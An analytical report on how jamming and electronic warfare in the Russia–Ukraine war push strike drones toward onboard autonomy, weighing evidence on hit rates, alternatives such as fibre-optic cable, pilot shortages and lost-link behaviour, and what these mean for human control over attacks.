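# How Battlefield Adaptation Pushes Weapons Toward Autonomy and Faster Software Updates

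## What is the adaptation cycle, and how might it change weapons?

Small uncrewed aircraft have become the main cause of casualties at the front in the Russia–Ukraine war. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, puts the drones' share of front-line losses at under 10 per cent in 2022 and over 70 per cent in 2025. Both armies therefore work hard to stop the other side's drones and to get their own through. This produces an adaptation cycle, in which one side fields a weapon, the other counters it, the first changes the weapon in reply, and the sequence repeats. Much of the cycle takes place in electronic warfare (EW), the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or listen to an opponent's radios, radars and navigation.

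Many officials and analysts expect this contest to push weapons toward autonomy, with the drone's own computer taking over more of the operator's tasks. Other armies want to adapt as fast as Ukraine does. The Kyiv School of Economics, for instance, interprets the Pentagon's July 2025 memorandum on drones as an attempt to copy how quickly Ukraine moves from prototype to front line and back.

### Flying by radio, and losing the radio

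The central weapon in this contest is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies using its onboard camera and that usually carries an explosive charge. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's drones at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the kit at a public event transcribed in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). It consists of a simple four-rotor drone, a remote control station and goggles that show the pilot the camera's view. The drone costs roughly $200 to $1,000. Its control link uses one radio channel to send commands to the drone and another to return video, and the pilot needs both to steer the drone and see where it is going.

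Jamming drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone. Viktor Taran (2025), in *Radio frequencies become a new frontline in the Russian-Ukrainian war*, compares the two to builders shouting instructions across a construction site when an intruder arrives with a megaphone. The builders are as loud as before but can't hear each other. A drone that loses its link crashes, or flies back if it has that function, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). The portable jammers that troops place around trenches and vehicles protect a circle of a few hundred metres, while larger stations further back cover much more ground.

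Drones also lose their radio links for reasons other than Russian jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, points out that hills and buildings block radio waves, so a drone can lose contact with its pilot by flying behind them. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time, added that Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones.

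Spoofers send counterfeit versions of the faint satellite signals that a drone uses to calculate its position. The drone then calculates a false position and flies off course while its instruments show nothing wrong. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russia has improved its navigation antennas so much that ordinary jamming now does little to them, and this pushes Ukrainian EW toward spoofing. Spoofing matters most against long-range drones, which follow a planned route by satellite position, and less against FPV drones, whose pilots can steer by what they see.

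### One round of the cycle

In the first year of the full-scale war, both armies relied on commercial quadcopters that were easy to jam because their radios used a standard frequency. Within months, operators of the Chinese-made Mavic received new firmware (the software built into a device) that let them change frequency, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026).

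A later round shows how much advantage such a change can give. *Fighting flight* (2025), an Economist article on the radio contest, reports that in July 2024 Russian drones in southern Donbas abruptly switched to a band that Ukrainian jammers did not cover. The drones flew deep behind the lines, cut off units and destroyed tens of vehicles a day, in what the Ukrainian EW specialist Serhii Beskrestnov called a "Russian safari". Ukrainian troops stabilised the situation only weeks later, after they had worked out what was happening and obtained jammers for the new band.

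The delay occurs because each jammer covers only certain bands, and a unit without the right jammer must order one. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Istek, who leads EW in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit orders equipment in batches and cannot meet all its needs at once. A new frequency therefore works until the other side has bought jammers that cover it. When Russian drones began using an unusual video frequency in 2026, RBC-Ukraine wrote of a "window of effectiveness" that would last until Ukraine adapted its jammers.

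Another response to jamming is terminal guidance, which Ukrainian makers call "last-mile" guidance. Software steers the drone to a target that a person has already chosen, so the drone doesn't need its radio link over the final stretch, where jamming is heaviest. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that the CSIS study describes, the pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software then flies the rest of the way. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but if a jammer on the target cuts it, the drone carries on. An alternative is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it, instead of by radio.

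This account simplifies the order of events. The idea of terminal guidance is older than the full-scale war, so engineers did not invent it in response to the switch of July 2024. In the trade publication C4ISRNET (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre had already described a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to write software for groups of drones that could expect only very limited communication with their commander.

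Countermeasures continue when a drone uses onboard guidance, but they target its sensors instead of its link to the operator. *Fighting flight* mentions trials of flashing lights that dazzle a drone's camera, and the CSIS study describes decoys and camouflage that force Ukrainian engineers to keep retraining their recognition software.

Estimates of the pace of adaptation range from a week to a few months. Major Dmytro Tolstoluzhsky of Ukraine's defence ministry says in *Fighting flight* that a major change in either drones or EW comes every eight to 12 weeks. Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on 38 interviews, quotes a participant who sees change every week. It also gives four to six weeks for major modifications to long-range drones. These are practitioners' impressions of different kinds of changes, and nobody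 seems to have counted them.

### What a drone can do for itself

Onboard autonomy means functions that a drone performs with its own computer, without commands from an operator. Four of these functions matter here, and a drone may have one without the others.

- **Navigation** keeps the drone on course and tells it where it is. Where satellite signals are unreliable, some drones compare what their cameras see with stored maps or satellite pictures.
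- **Recognition** picks out objects in the video and labels them as, say, a tank or a truck. It can advise a pilot without steering anything.
- **Terminal guidance** flies the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen.
- **Area search** looks for targets of set types in a set area, and may attack without a person choosing the particular target.

The gap between the last two is the widest in the list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, treats last-mile autonomy as a fail-safe for when interference interrupts control, and distinguishes it from systems that search vast areas for targets. Manufacturers tend instead to present autonomy as a series of levels. The Kyiv School of Economics describes a five-level plan by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law: terminal guidance, automatic bombing, autonomous target selection, autonomous navigation and full autonomy. By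 2025 the company had put the first level into production.

The functions need not arrive in the order a ladder suggests. A long-range drone can fly itself hundreds of kilometres to fixed coordinates without recognising anything on the way. Area search is largely a combination of the other three functions plus permission to attack. A drone that already has all three may need only a small piece of software to search an area and attack what it finds, and whether to add it is more a decision for a commander or a government than for an engineer.

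With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. In the usual example, given by Fortune (2023), a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) can recommend an attack, but an operator has to initiate it. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon may attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The CSIS study notes that Ukraine has no legal definition and that people there often call any drone with basic automatic functions "autonomous".

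The same study uses terms loosely in other places. It applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems whose autonomous functions operators can override, which is closer to human-on-the-loop supervision. It also describes a drone guided by its target lock as proceeding without a human in the loop, although a pilot picked the target. Both descriptions can fit a single flight. A person approves the attack, then the link drops and nobody can call it off in the remaining seconds. Supervision needs a working link, so jamming ends it immediately, and any remaining human control depends on what the pilot saw and understood when locking on.

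### From jamming to weaker control, in four steps

The worry about the adaptation cycle is a chain of four claims:

1. Contested links and sensors move functions from the operator onto the drone.
2. Each countermeasure calls for new software.
3. Short cycles squeeze testing.
4. Together these changes weaken human control and reliability.

People who build, use and study the drones do attribute their growing autonomy to jamming. At the CSIS event, Bondar said that the main function of AI on these drones is to overcome jamming and spoofing. Molloy describes terminal guidance as an upgrade in response to electronic warfare. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, judges that Russian jamming has failed to keep pace with Ukrainian drones that no longer need a link. Stronger evidence would be that units fit the software where jamming is heavy and leave it off where it is light,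 or that adoption rises and falls with jamming. Evidence that armies want the software for other reasons would weaken the claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists speed and cost beside resistance to jamming as the drivers of autonomous weapons. The CSIS study adds the difficulty of hitting moving vehicles, the shortage of skilled pilots and Ukraine's overall shortage of soldiers. Armies would want software that can hold its aim on a moving truck even if there were no jamming. The claim would also be weaker if both armies mostly answered jamming in ways that keep the pilot flying, such as new frequencies, satellite links or cables.

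Istek's unit examined the radio chip from a drone it had failed to jam and found that the chip supported a far wider range of frequencies than the Russians were using. A firmware update would be enough to move the drones to new frequencies again. Other responses to countermeasures involve hardware or tactics. One of Molloy's interviewees lists different circuit boards along with the software changes of a single year, and another says that route planning matters more than the drone itself in long-range strikes. An update that retunes a radio leaves the pilot's role unchanged. Only updates that change what the drone recognises, how it homes or when it may attack can affect human control.

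The third claim concerns testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system works as specified and suits its use. A short cycle does not show that anyone has cut these checks. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones who spoke at the same CSIS event, said that the whole sequence of research, development, testing and evaluation had shrunk from years to weeks, or at most several months, but that total does not show which parts shrank. A record of checks that makers or ministries dropped or shortened would settle the matter, as would a record of faults that surfaced in combat and that an ordinary trial would have caught. The Kyiv School of Economics describes Ukraine's routine as "development – combat testing – modification – combat testing", which can be read either way. Troops test constantly, but they do so under fire, where it is hard to tell whether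 a drone missed because of its software, the weather or the pilot. The claim would be much weaker if the time saved came mainly from cutting paperwork, such as codification, Ukraine's procedure for registering a military product for regular purchase and use. It would also be weaker if most updates were so narrow that a narrow retest covered them.

The best-known figures on reliability appear to contradict the fourth claim. According to the CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. These figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the systems, and the drones hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. The figures also measure whether a drone reached the object it had locked on to, not whether that object was a lawful target. Evidence for the claim would be strikes on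 the wrong targets or on friendly troops, or failures that began with an update.

Strong evidence that human control was weakening would be attacks that no person approved, or approvals that had become a formality. The Cipher Brief raises the possibility that safeguards could remain in name only when there are more targets than operators can review. There is one prominent but disputed case of attacks without human approval. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human decision to strike. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

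Other accounts give reason not to read much into a single test. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people kept control of lethal decisions, and in July 2026 Meduza wrote that every drone still needed at least one human operator. Earlier forecasts have also been premature. In early 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, said that soldiers might see fully autonomous weapons within six months. But the absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Mako points out, a drone that fights without a link may leave no video feed or operator's log. The attacks that would best support the claim are therefore the hardest to document.

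## Is jamming the main reason drones are being given more autonomy?

Jamming is the main reason for giving more autonomy to the small FPV drones at the front, followed closely by a shortage of skilled pilots. In long-range strikes, distance matters at least as much as jamming. For interceptors, which Ukraine sends up to destroy other drones, the main reason is speed.

### Why the link fails in the last seconds

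A jammer usually sits beside whatever it protects. As a drone approaches, the jammer's signal gets stronger and the pilot's, which may come from ten kilometres away, gets weaker. The pilot can therefore have a good picture for almost the whole route and lose it just before impact.

Hills, trees and buildings tend to cut the link at the same stage, because a drone descending toward a truck or a dugout drops below the radio horizon. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, the Slovak volunteer Jakub Jajcay (2025) describes the workaround he saw during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team. Pilots climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped inertia would carry it the rest of the way, which made it much harder to hit anything as small as a doorway.

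Terminal guidance removes the need for the link in the last stage of flight. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm tracks the target in the camera image and a second flies the drone. But the pilot has to see and lock the target before the link is lost. Guidance doesn't help if the jammer cuts the link before the drone is close enough for its camera to make out the target, or if the target comes into view only after the drone has dropped behind a hill and lost the signal.

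Map-matching replaces the satellite signal and works by day and by night, according to *Smart weapons*, a Ministry of Defence of Ukraine page about AI on Ukrainian drones. Long-range drones need it most, because they must cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare along the border that CSIS describes as 60 kilometres wide. Map-matching only determines the drone's position, and doesn't find a target or restore the pilot's link or video.

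### What guidance does to the hit rate

The best evidence on how much jamming matters is the hit rate, the share of launched drones that strike the intended target. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, independent of the others, an attacker needs on average 1/*p* drones for one hit, which is ten drones at 10 per cent and 1.25 at 80 per cent.

The figures below come from four sources. CSIS collected estimates in interviews. Jajcay counted his own team's manually piloted sorties. Oleh Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays Le Monde's reporting on Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, which bought The Fourth Law's module. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports preliminary results that The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, gave for one brigade that uses his products.

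| Who supplied the figure | Who or what flew the last stretch | Hit rate | Drones per hit (1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS interviewees | Ordinary pilots | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| CSIS interviewees | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| CSIS interviewees | Guidance software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Jajcay's own count | His team's pilots | 43% | 2.3 |
| A Nemesis pilot, via Velhan | Guidance software | about 50% | 2 |
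| Azhnyuk, via Kyiv Independent | Pilots, then guidance software | 20%, then 80% | 5, then 1.3 |

CSIS's most quoted claim is that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Needing eight or nine drones means a hit rate of 11 to 13 per cent, so the baseline is ordinary crews. Compared with highly skilled pilots, guidance saves about two drones per hit at most. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

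Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent increases the average number of hits per drone fivefold, but the gain is larger for a commander who needs to be fairly sure of a hit. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, a unit needs 15 drones at the lower rate and only two at the higher. At the lower rate it may need more than 15, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next.

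Jajcay's count is the most useful of the four because it shows why drones failed. His team succeeded in 43 per cent of its sorties. Russian jamming caused 31 per cent to fail, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent, the drone reached its target but the charge didn't explode. Radio interference of all kinds thus caused about two-thirds of the failures. If guidance had overcome all of it, and those sorties had then succeeded as often as the others, the team's success rate would have been about 68 per cent, close to CSIS's figure for guided drones. That is a best case based on one team in one sector, and Jajcay doesn't say how many sorties he counted. His commanders also sometimes insisted on flights when Russian jammers were almost certainly working. Even so, his count makes it plausible that jamming alone explains most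 of the improvement from guidance.

The first combat results fell short of that best case. Drones with The Fourth Law's module hit their targets in all ten of the first test launches, but in roughly half of the Nemesis brigade's first 20 strikes. Ten hits in 20 strikes is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, so the sample is too small to show whether CSIS's interviewees were too optimistic.

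Figures from 2026 are harder to compare. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources that put the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 per cent, with large differences between units. It also cites data from Ukrainian special operators who needed 10 to 15 FPV drones to disable one heavily protected Russian vehicle, or 7 to 10 per cent effectiveness per drone. One reason for the gap is that not every hit knocks out the vehicle. In the paper's model, which uses estimated inputs, 72 per cent of FPV drones hit a standard armoured vehicle without anti-drone defences, but only 50 per cent knock it out. Better steering helps little if the charge is too weak or a metal cage stops it.

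Other 2026 figures come from sellers or don't include a hit rate. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), the president of the American company Shield AI said that munitions using its software hit at least 75 per cent of the time. A defence source told the publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets, a mid-range strike drone from an American company, in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance, but didn't say how many hit.

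Besides jamming, drones face Russian air defences, which shoot them down whether or not they need a link. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a finding by the London defence institute RUSI that only around 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended targets. Success rates also go out of date. In June 2026 the long-range FP-1 drone was only beginning to recover from what Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* calls a long and steep decline.

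### Beating the jammer and keeping the pilot

Jamming can be countered without autonomy. Russia's main answer for its FPV drones was the fibre-optic cable, which gives jammers no radio signal to disrupt, works behind hills and buildings, and leaves the pilot in control until impact. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fibre-optic drones can strike at more than 30 kilometres and helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region untenable before its troops withdrew in March 2025. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports an estimate by the Ukrainian analyst Tatarigami that 60 per cent of Russian FPV drones in some key sectors now fly on cable.

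Ukraine was slower than Russia to supply its troops with fibre-optic drones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian military analyst says they make up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. The article describes crews who drove out under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Russia buys ready-wound spools from China, while Ukrainian manufacturers mostly wind the fragile fibre themselves on homemade machines, and a momentary power cut can ruin a batch. Supply has since grown quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports 374,000 deliveries under state contracts in 2025 and almost as many again by April 2026, a monthly rate about three times the 2025 average.

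Cable has limits that more production won't remove. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or battery. Most units operate at distances of 15 to 25 kilometres. Jajcay, who didn't fly these drones himself, says the cable can snag on obstacles and the drone can't circle a target or double back without tangling it. Several operators he spoke to resisted using cable drones. At the time, ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone.

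Changing frequency helps only until the other side adapts its jammers, and it requires a free frequency. Jajcay recalls as many as a dozen teams competing for a handful of channels and waiting up to half an hour to take off. A relay drone hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and passes the signal on. It helps more when hills block the signal than when a jammer is beside the target. It also has to be in position when the attack drone needs it, and CSIS found that relays are often unavailable when the front moves.

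Satellite links reach further, but they depend on the satellite operator. In February 2026 the American company SpaceX cut off thousands of smuggled or stolen Starlink terminals, which Russian forces had used to steer some long-range attack drones. Russian developers turned to mesh radio, in which each drone relays signals for the others, so a jammer has to block the whole network. Mesh modems, like the fibre, come from China.

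| Answer to jamming | Works against a jammer at the target? | Works behind hills and buildings? | Can the pilot still call off the attack at the end? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weight, range, snagging, supply of fibre |
| New frequency | Until jammers cover it | No | While the link lasts | Crowded bands |
| Relay drone | A little | Often | While the link lasts | An extra drone in the right place |
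| Satellite link | Better than ordinary radio | Usually | While the link lasts | Cost of terminals, dependence on the operator |
| Terminal guidance | If the pilot locks on first | If the pilot locks on first | Not once the link drops | Camera, weather, a clear view of the target |

The difference between the two armies suggests that jamming creates the need for a countermeasure, and supply determines which one an army can use. According to Washington Post figures cited by Euromaidan Press, China shipped about 530,000 kilometres of optical fibre to Russia in August 2025 and about 116 kilometres to Ukraine. An army without enough fibre has more reason to put guidance on the drone. Ukraine's shortage of pilots is another reason, so fibre supply can't be the whole explanation.

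Armies also combine these responses to jamming. GIS's *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers in a Ukrainian unit's workshop who were still refining both cable and radio control in January 2026. The Kolibri, a Ukrainian FPV drone, has both a two-band radio and terminal guidance (DroneXL, 2026). Accuracy can also recover without any change on the operator's side. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian EW. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) attribute this to modernised satellite navigation.

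### Too few pilots

CSIS's own figures suggest that jamming isn't the only reason. Highly skilled pilots hit their targets about three times as often as ordinary crews facing the same kinds of jammers. Some of the difference may come from skill at avoiding jammers, but much of it comes from skill at flying. An FPV drone doesn't hold itself steady as a commercial quadcopter does, and its video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late, by which time a moving truck may have turned. Software on the drone receives the video without that delay.

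Good pilots take a long time to train. According to Jajcay, the standard Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, but he thought its graduates still needed a good deal of practice, and most of the pilots he met had learned on the job. CSIS's interviewees said soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The shorter training matters even more when crews are targets, because an army can replace someone with a day's training much faster than someone with months of practice.

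Ukraine has about one soldier for every three Russian soldiers, according to the Kyiv Independent. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the military analyst Rob Lee calls manpower Ukraine's biggest problem since its 2023 summer offensive and says that drones have largely compensated for it. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, which they would presumably want even without Russian jamming. Ifri, the French institute that published the study by Kostiuk and colleagues, says that guidance is most common where jamming breaks the link, but that it is also used to lighten the pilot's work in the most dangerous part of the flight.

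Terminal guidance reduces the skill pilots need but not the number of pilots, since each drone still needs one to find the target and lock on. To reduce that number, one operator has to control several drones, and nobody can fly three FPV drones by hand at once, even over a perfect link. The German-American company Auterion reports a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator attacked three targets while software handled the formation and the final approach. Its chief executive calls the one-pilot, one-drone model obsolete. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV force a hundredfold.

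RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that nobody has used such "swarms" on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. The goal of having one operator control many drones therefore helps explain companies' plans, but not yet the drones soldiers fly.

### Distance and speed

A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres leaves ordinary radio range long before it reaches a jammer, and a satellite terminal may cost too much to lose with every cheap drone. Ukraine's long-range drones therefore follow planned routes, often with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The attack itself needn't be autonomous. CSIS found that operators of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, still flew the final approach mainly by hand.

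Jamming and distance are both reasons to give more autonomy to mid-range drones such as the Hornet, which reaches more than 200 kilometres. The American journalist David Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described, first for FPV drones in 2025 and then for mid-range drones in 2026. But a Hornet over a Russian supply road is also far beyond the reach of a pilot's own radio. Lee says that units can fit a Starlink terminal to it, which solves the distance problem and keeps a person watching, and the drone also has software for when the link fails.

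Interceptors are the clearest case of a different motive, the speed of the targets. Ukraine uses them in large numbers against the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities, and they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. Much of this fighting takes place over Ukrainian territory, away from the jammers that guard Russian positions. But Russia now has jet-powered attack drones, and *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Zoriana Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

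Marc Lange, who tests interceptors, calculates how much delay matters in a head-on attack. A Russian drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour and an interceptor flying at 250 close at 650 kilometres an hour, or about 180 metres a second. They travel 36 metres closer during a delay of a fifth of a second between the camera and the pilot's hand, while the target, by Lange's estimate, is about half a square metre. A chase from behind gives the pilot more time, but few small drones can keep up the necessary speed for more than a minute or two. Software on board the interceptor avoids the radio delay, but the airframe still has to be fast enough.

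Manufacturers and the government have responded by automating most of the interception. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced, in *Next-generation interceptors*, a system that automates 95 per cent of the process from launch to impact and is already in combat trials near Kharkiv. The operator picks a target on a screen and orders the attack, and the drone does the rest. The ministry says the aim is to respond faster to mass attacks, and its announcement doesn't mention jamming. Janes describes a similar interceptor, whose guidance system takes over at launch, steers towards the target using radar and then follows it with a camera.

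Ukraine would want automated interceptors even without jamming, and jamming gives it one more reason. Ukraine got better at intercepting jet-powered drones in the autumn of 2026, but Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned that Starlink disruptions threatened that progress.

### Government targets and company sales

The Ministry of Defence aims to put computer vision and AI on all front-line drones. It counts more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones, but doesn't say what share of drones already carry such software. In 2024 Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. Bondar thinks the true number may have been much higher.

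A target of 100 per cent weakens the connection with jamming, because units will get the software whether or not they face heavy EW. The way companies sell it also weakens the connection. The Ukrainian manufacturer F-Drones has built terminal guidance into every LITAVR interceptor since March 2026 without raising the price, accepting a lower profit, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, an article on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET. The state-run outlet United24 Media reports that soldiers who fly drones with The Fourth Law's module also earn extra rewards. Once a manufacturer supplies guidance as standard, its presence on a drone is weak evidence of how much jamming a particular unit faces.

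Companies that sell autonomy have a financial reason to promote it, and the most enthusiastic forecasts come from them. In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most front-line drones would have guidance like his company's within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons. Bondar, whose hit-rate figures such companies often quote, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI on drones. "War's also a business," she told Kyiv Independent. The demand is still real. The Nemesis brigade, for example, bought 100 modules for its own use.

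Ukraine's store of combat video, including a collection of five million labelled frames, makes recognition software easier to build. This helps developers add autonomy to drones, whatever its purpose.

### Do chips, cameras and cost hold autonomy back?

Sceptics reply that a cheap drone can't carry the computer or camera that real autonomy needs, whatever the motives for adding it. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone-guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making a product people could fully trust. A drone has much less room for a computer than a car does, and it needs autonomy most when it can't connect to a larger one elsewhere.

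Cost is a weak objection to terminal guidance. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. If guidance makes a drone 10 per cent more expensive, it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 per cent. RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* reports that guidance makes strikes two to four times as effective, and even a small part of that gain would cover the price. The saving depends on how often the crew would hit without guidance. Jajcay estimates that a sortie costs about $500 in materiel, so his team paid about $1,160 for each hit. A guided drone at $550 that hits half the time, as in the Nemesis brigade's first strikes, costs $1,100 per hit. A crew that hits 15 per cent of the time without guidance pays about $3,300 per hit, which would fall to $1,100 with it.

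Cost matters more for interceptors, which need speed as well as software. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said in September 2026 that Ukraine could build interceptors to match Russian jet drones, which reach 650 kilometres an hour. The difficulty was producing them cheaply in large numbers, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026).

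Chips and cameras limit what a drone can recognise. Most of Ukraine's combat video comes from cheap analogue cameras, and Bondar said in 2025 that software trained on this footage could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade said it was extremely difficult to recognise soldiers on foot reliably without advanced optics. Weather is another problem. In a test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of an autonomous strike drone and sent it off course for some 20 minutes before it corrected itself.

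These limits matter much less when a pilot has already picked the target, because the software only has to track one object. They matter most for drones that search for targets themselves, and the hardware for those drones has been improving. By 2026, a Hornet operator could tell the drone what kind of target to look for and watch the software draw boxes around candidates during the flight. Lee, who otherwise praises the system, says some of the boxes are false positives.

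## What does a strike drone do when it loses its control link?

A drone's response to losing its control link has to be programmed before take-off, because nobody can send it instructions once the link fails. Engineers call this response lost-link behaviour. A hobbyist camera drone typically hovers and waits for the signal, lands, or flies back to where it took off, which suits an aircraft that its owner wants back.

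Landing, hovering and flying home all suit a one-way strike drone badly. Landing leaves a live explosive on the ground, and hovering drains the battery and makes the drone easy to shoot down. Flying home is often impossible. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military commentator and flight instructor, says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that a drone on a one-way mission uses almost all its energy on the way out.

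Some strike drones run civilian software. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, flies an aircraft along a list of waypoints. At each waypoint, the aircraft can either continue to the next one or wait for commands (Weaver, 2025, *Walking Into Spiderwebs*). If the last waypoint is a target and the aircraft carries an explosive charge, continuing along the route results in an attack.

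### The decision tree

A drone with all the functions described earlier might work through these questions in order:

1. Does the link come back within a set time? If so, the pilot takes over again.
2. If not, has a pilot already locked the drone onto a target? If so, it continues to that target.
3. If there is no lock, does the drone hold the coordinates of a target, such as its last known position? If so, it flies on to that point and attacks it.
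4. If it has no coordinates, does it have permission to search? If so, it looks for targets of set types in a set area.
5. If none of these applies, it aborts by landing, crashing or destroying itself.

Designers can reorder the questions or leave some out. A cautious designer would delete the fourth, and a very cautious one would go straight from the first to the fifth. Burak Oktenli, writing about drone swarms in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), argues that the design determines where a human makes the decision, and that a commander can't find a human decision afterwards if the design never required one. The same is true of a single drone's lost-link rules.

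| Behaviour | Who chose the target, and when? | Can anyone still call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Abort or self-destruct | Nobody; the maker or the unit set the rule before launch | There is no attack to call off |
| Fly on to a set point | A planner before launch, or the pilot during the flight | Only if the link returns |
| Continue to a locked target | The pilot, usually seconds before the link failed | Only if the link returns in the seconds left |
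| Search an area | A person set the area and target types before launch; software picks the particular target after the link fails | Only if the link returns |

Flying on to a set point is the oldest of the three attacking behaviours and needs no recognition software. In Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026), a soldier uses a laptop to program each mid-range drone with its target before launch. This works well against a fixed target such as a depot, but badly against anything that moves. The drone also depends on accurate navigation. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) quotes the ministry's warning that Russian jammers and spoofers can disrupt navigation more than 50 kilometres behind the front.

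Long-range drones often explode a certain time after launch, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, which presents this as a way to stop Russia from studying the technology. Such a timer also improves safety by limiting how far a stray drone can fly, but the drone explodes regardless of what is below it.

Gunners have never been able to recall an artillery shell, and the pilots Jajcay watched had no control over the last stretch, when their drones coasted toward targets on inertia. But a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, whereas a drone locked onto a moving target follows it to places the pilot never considered, and a searching drone can attack something the pilot never saw.

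### The airfield strikes of June 2025

The best-known claim about lost links comes from Operation Spider's Web, in which the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. One base was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SSU said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and that their warheads went off automatically on contact with a specific target.

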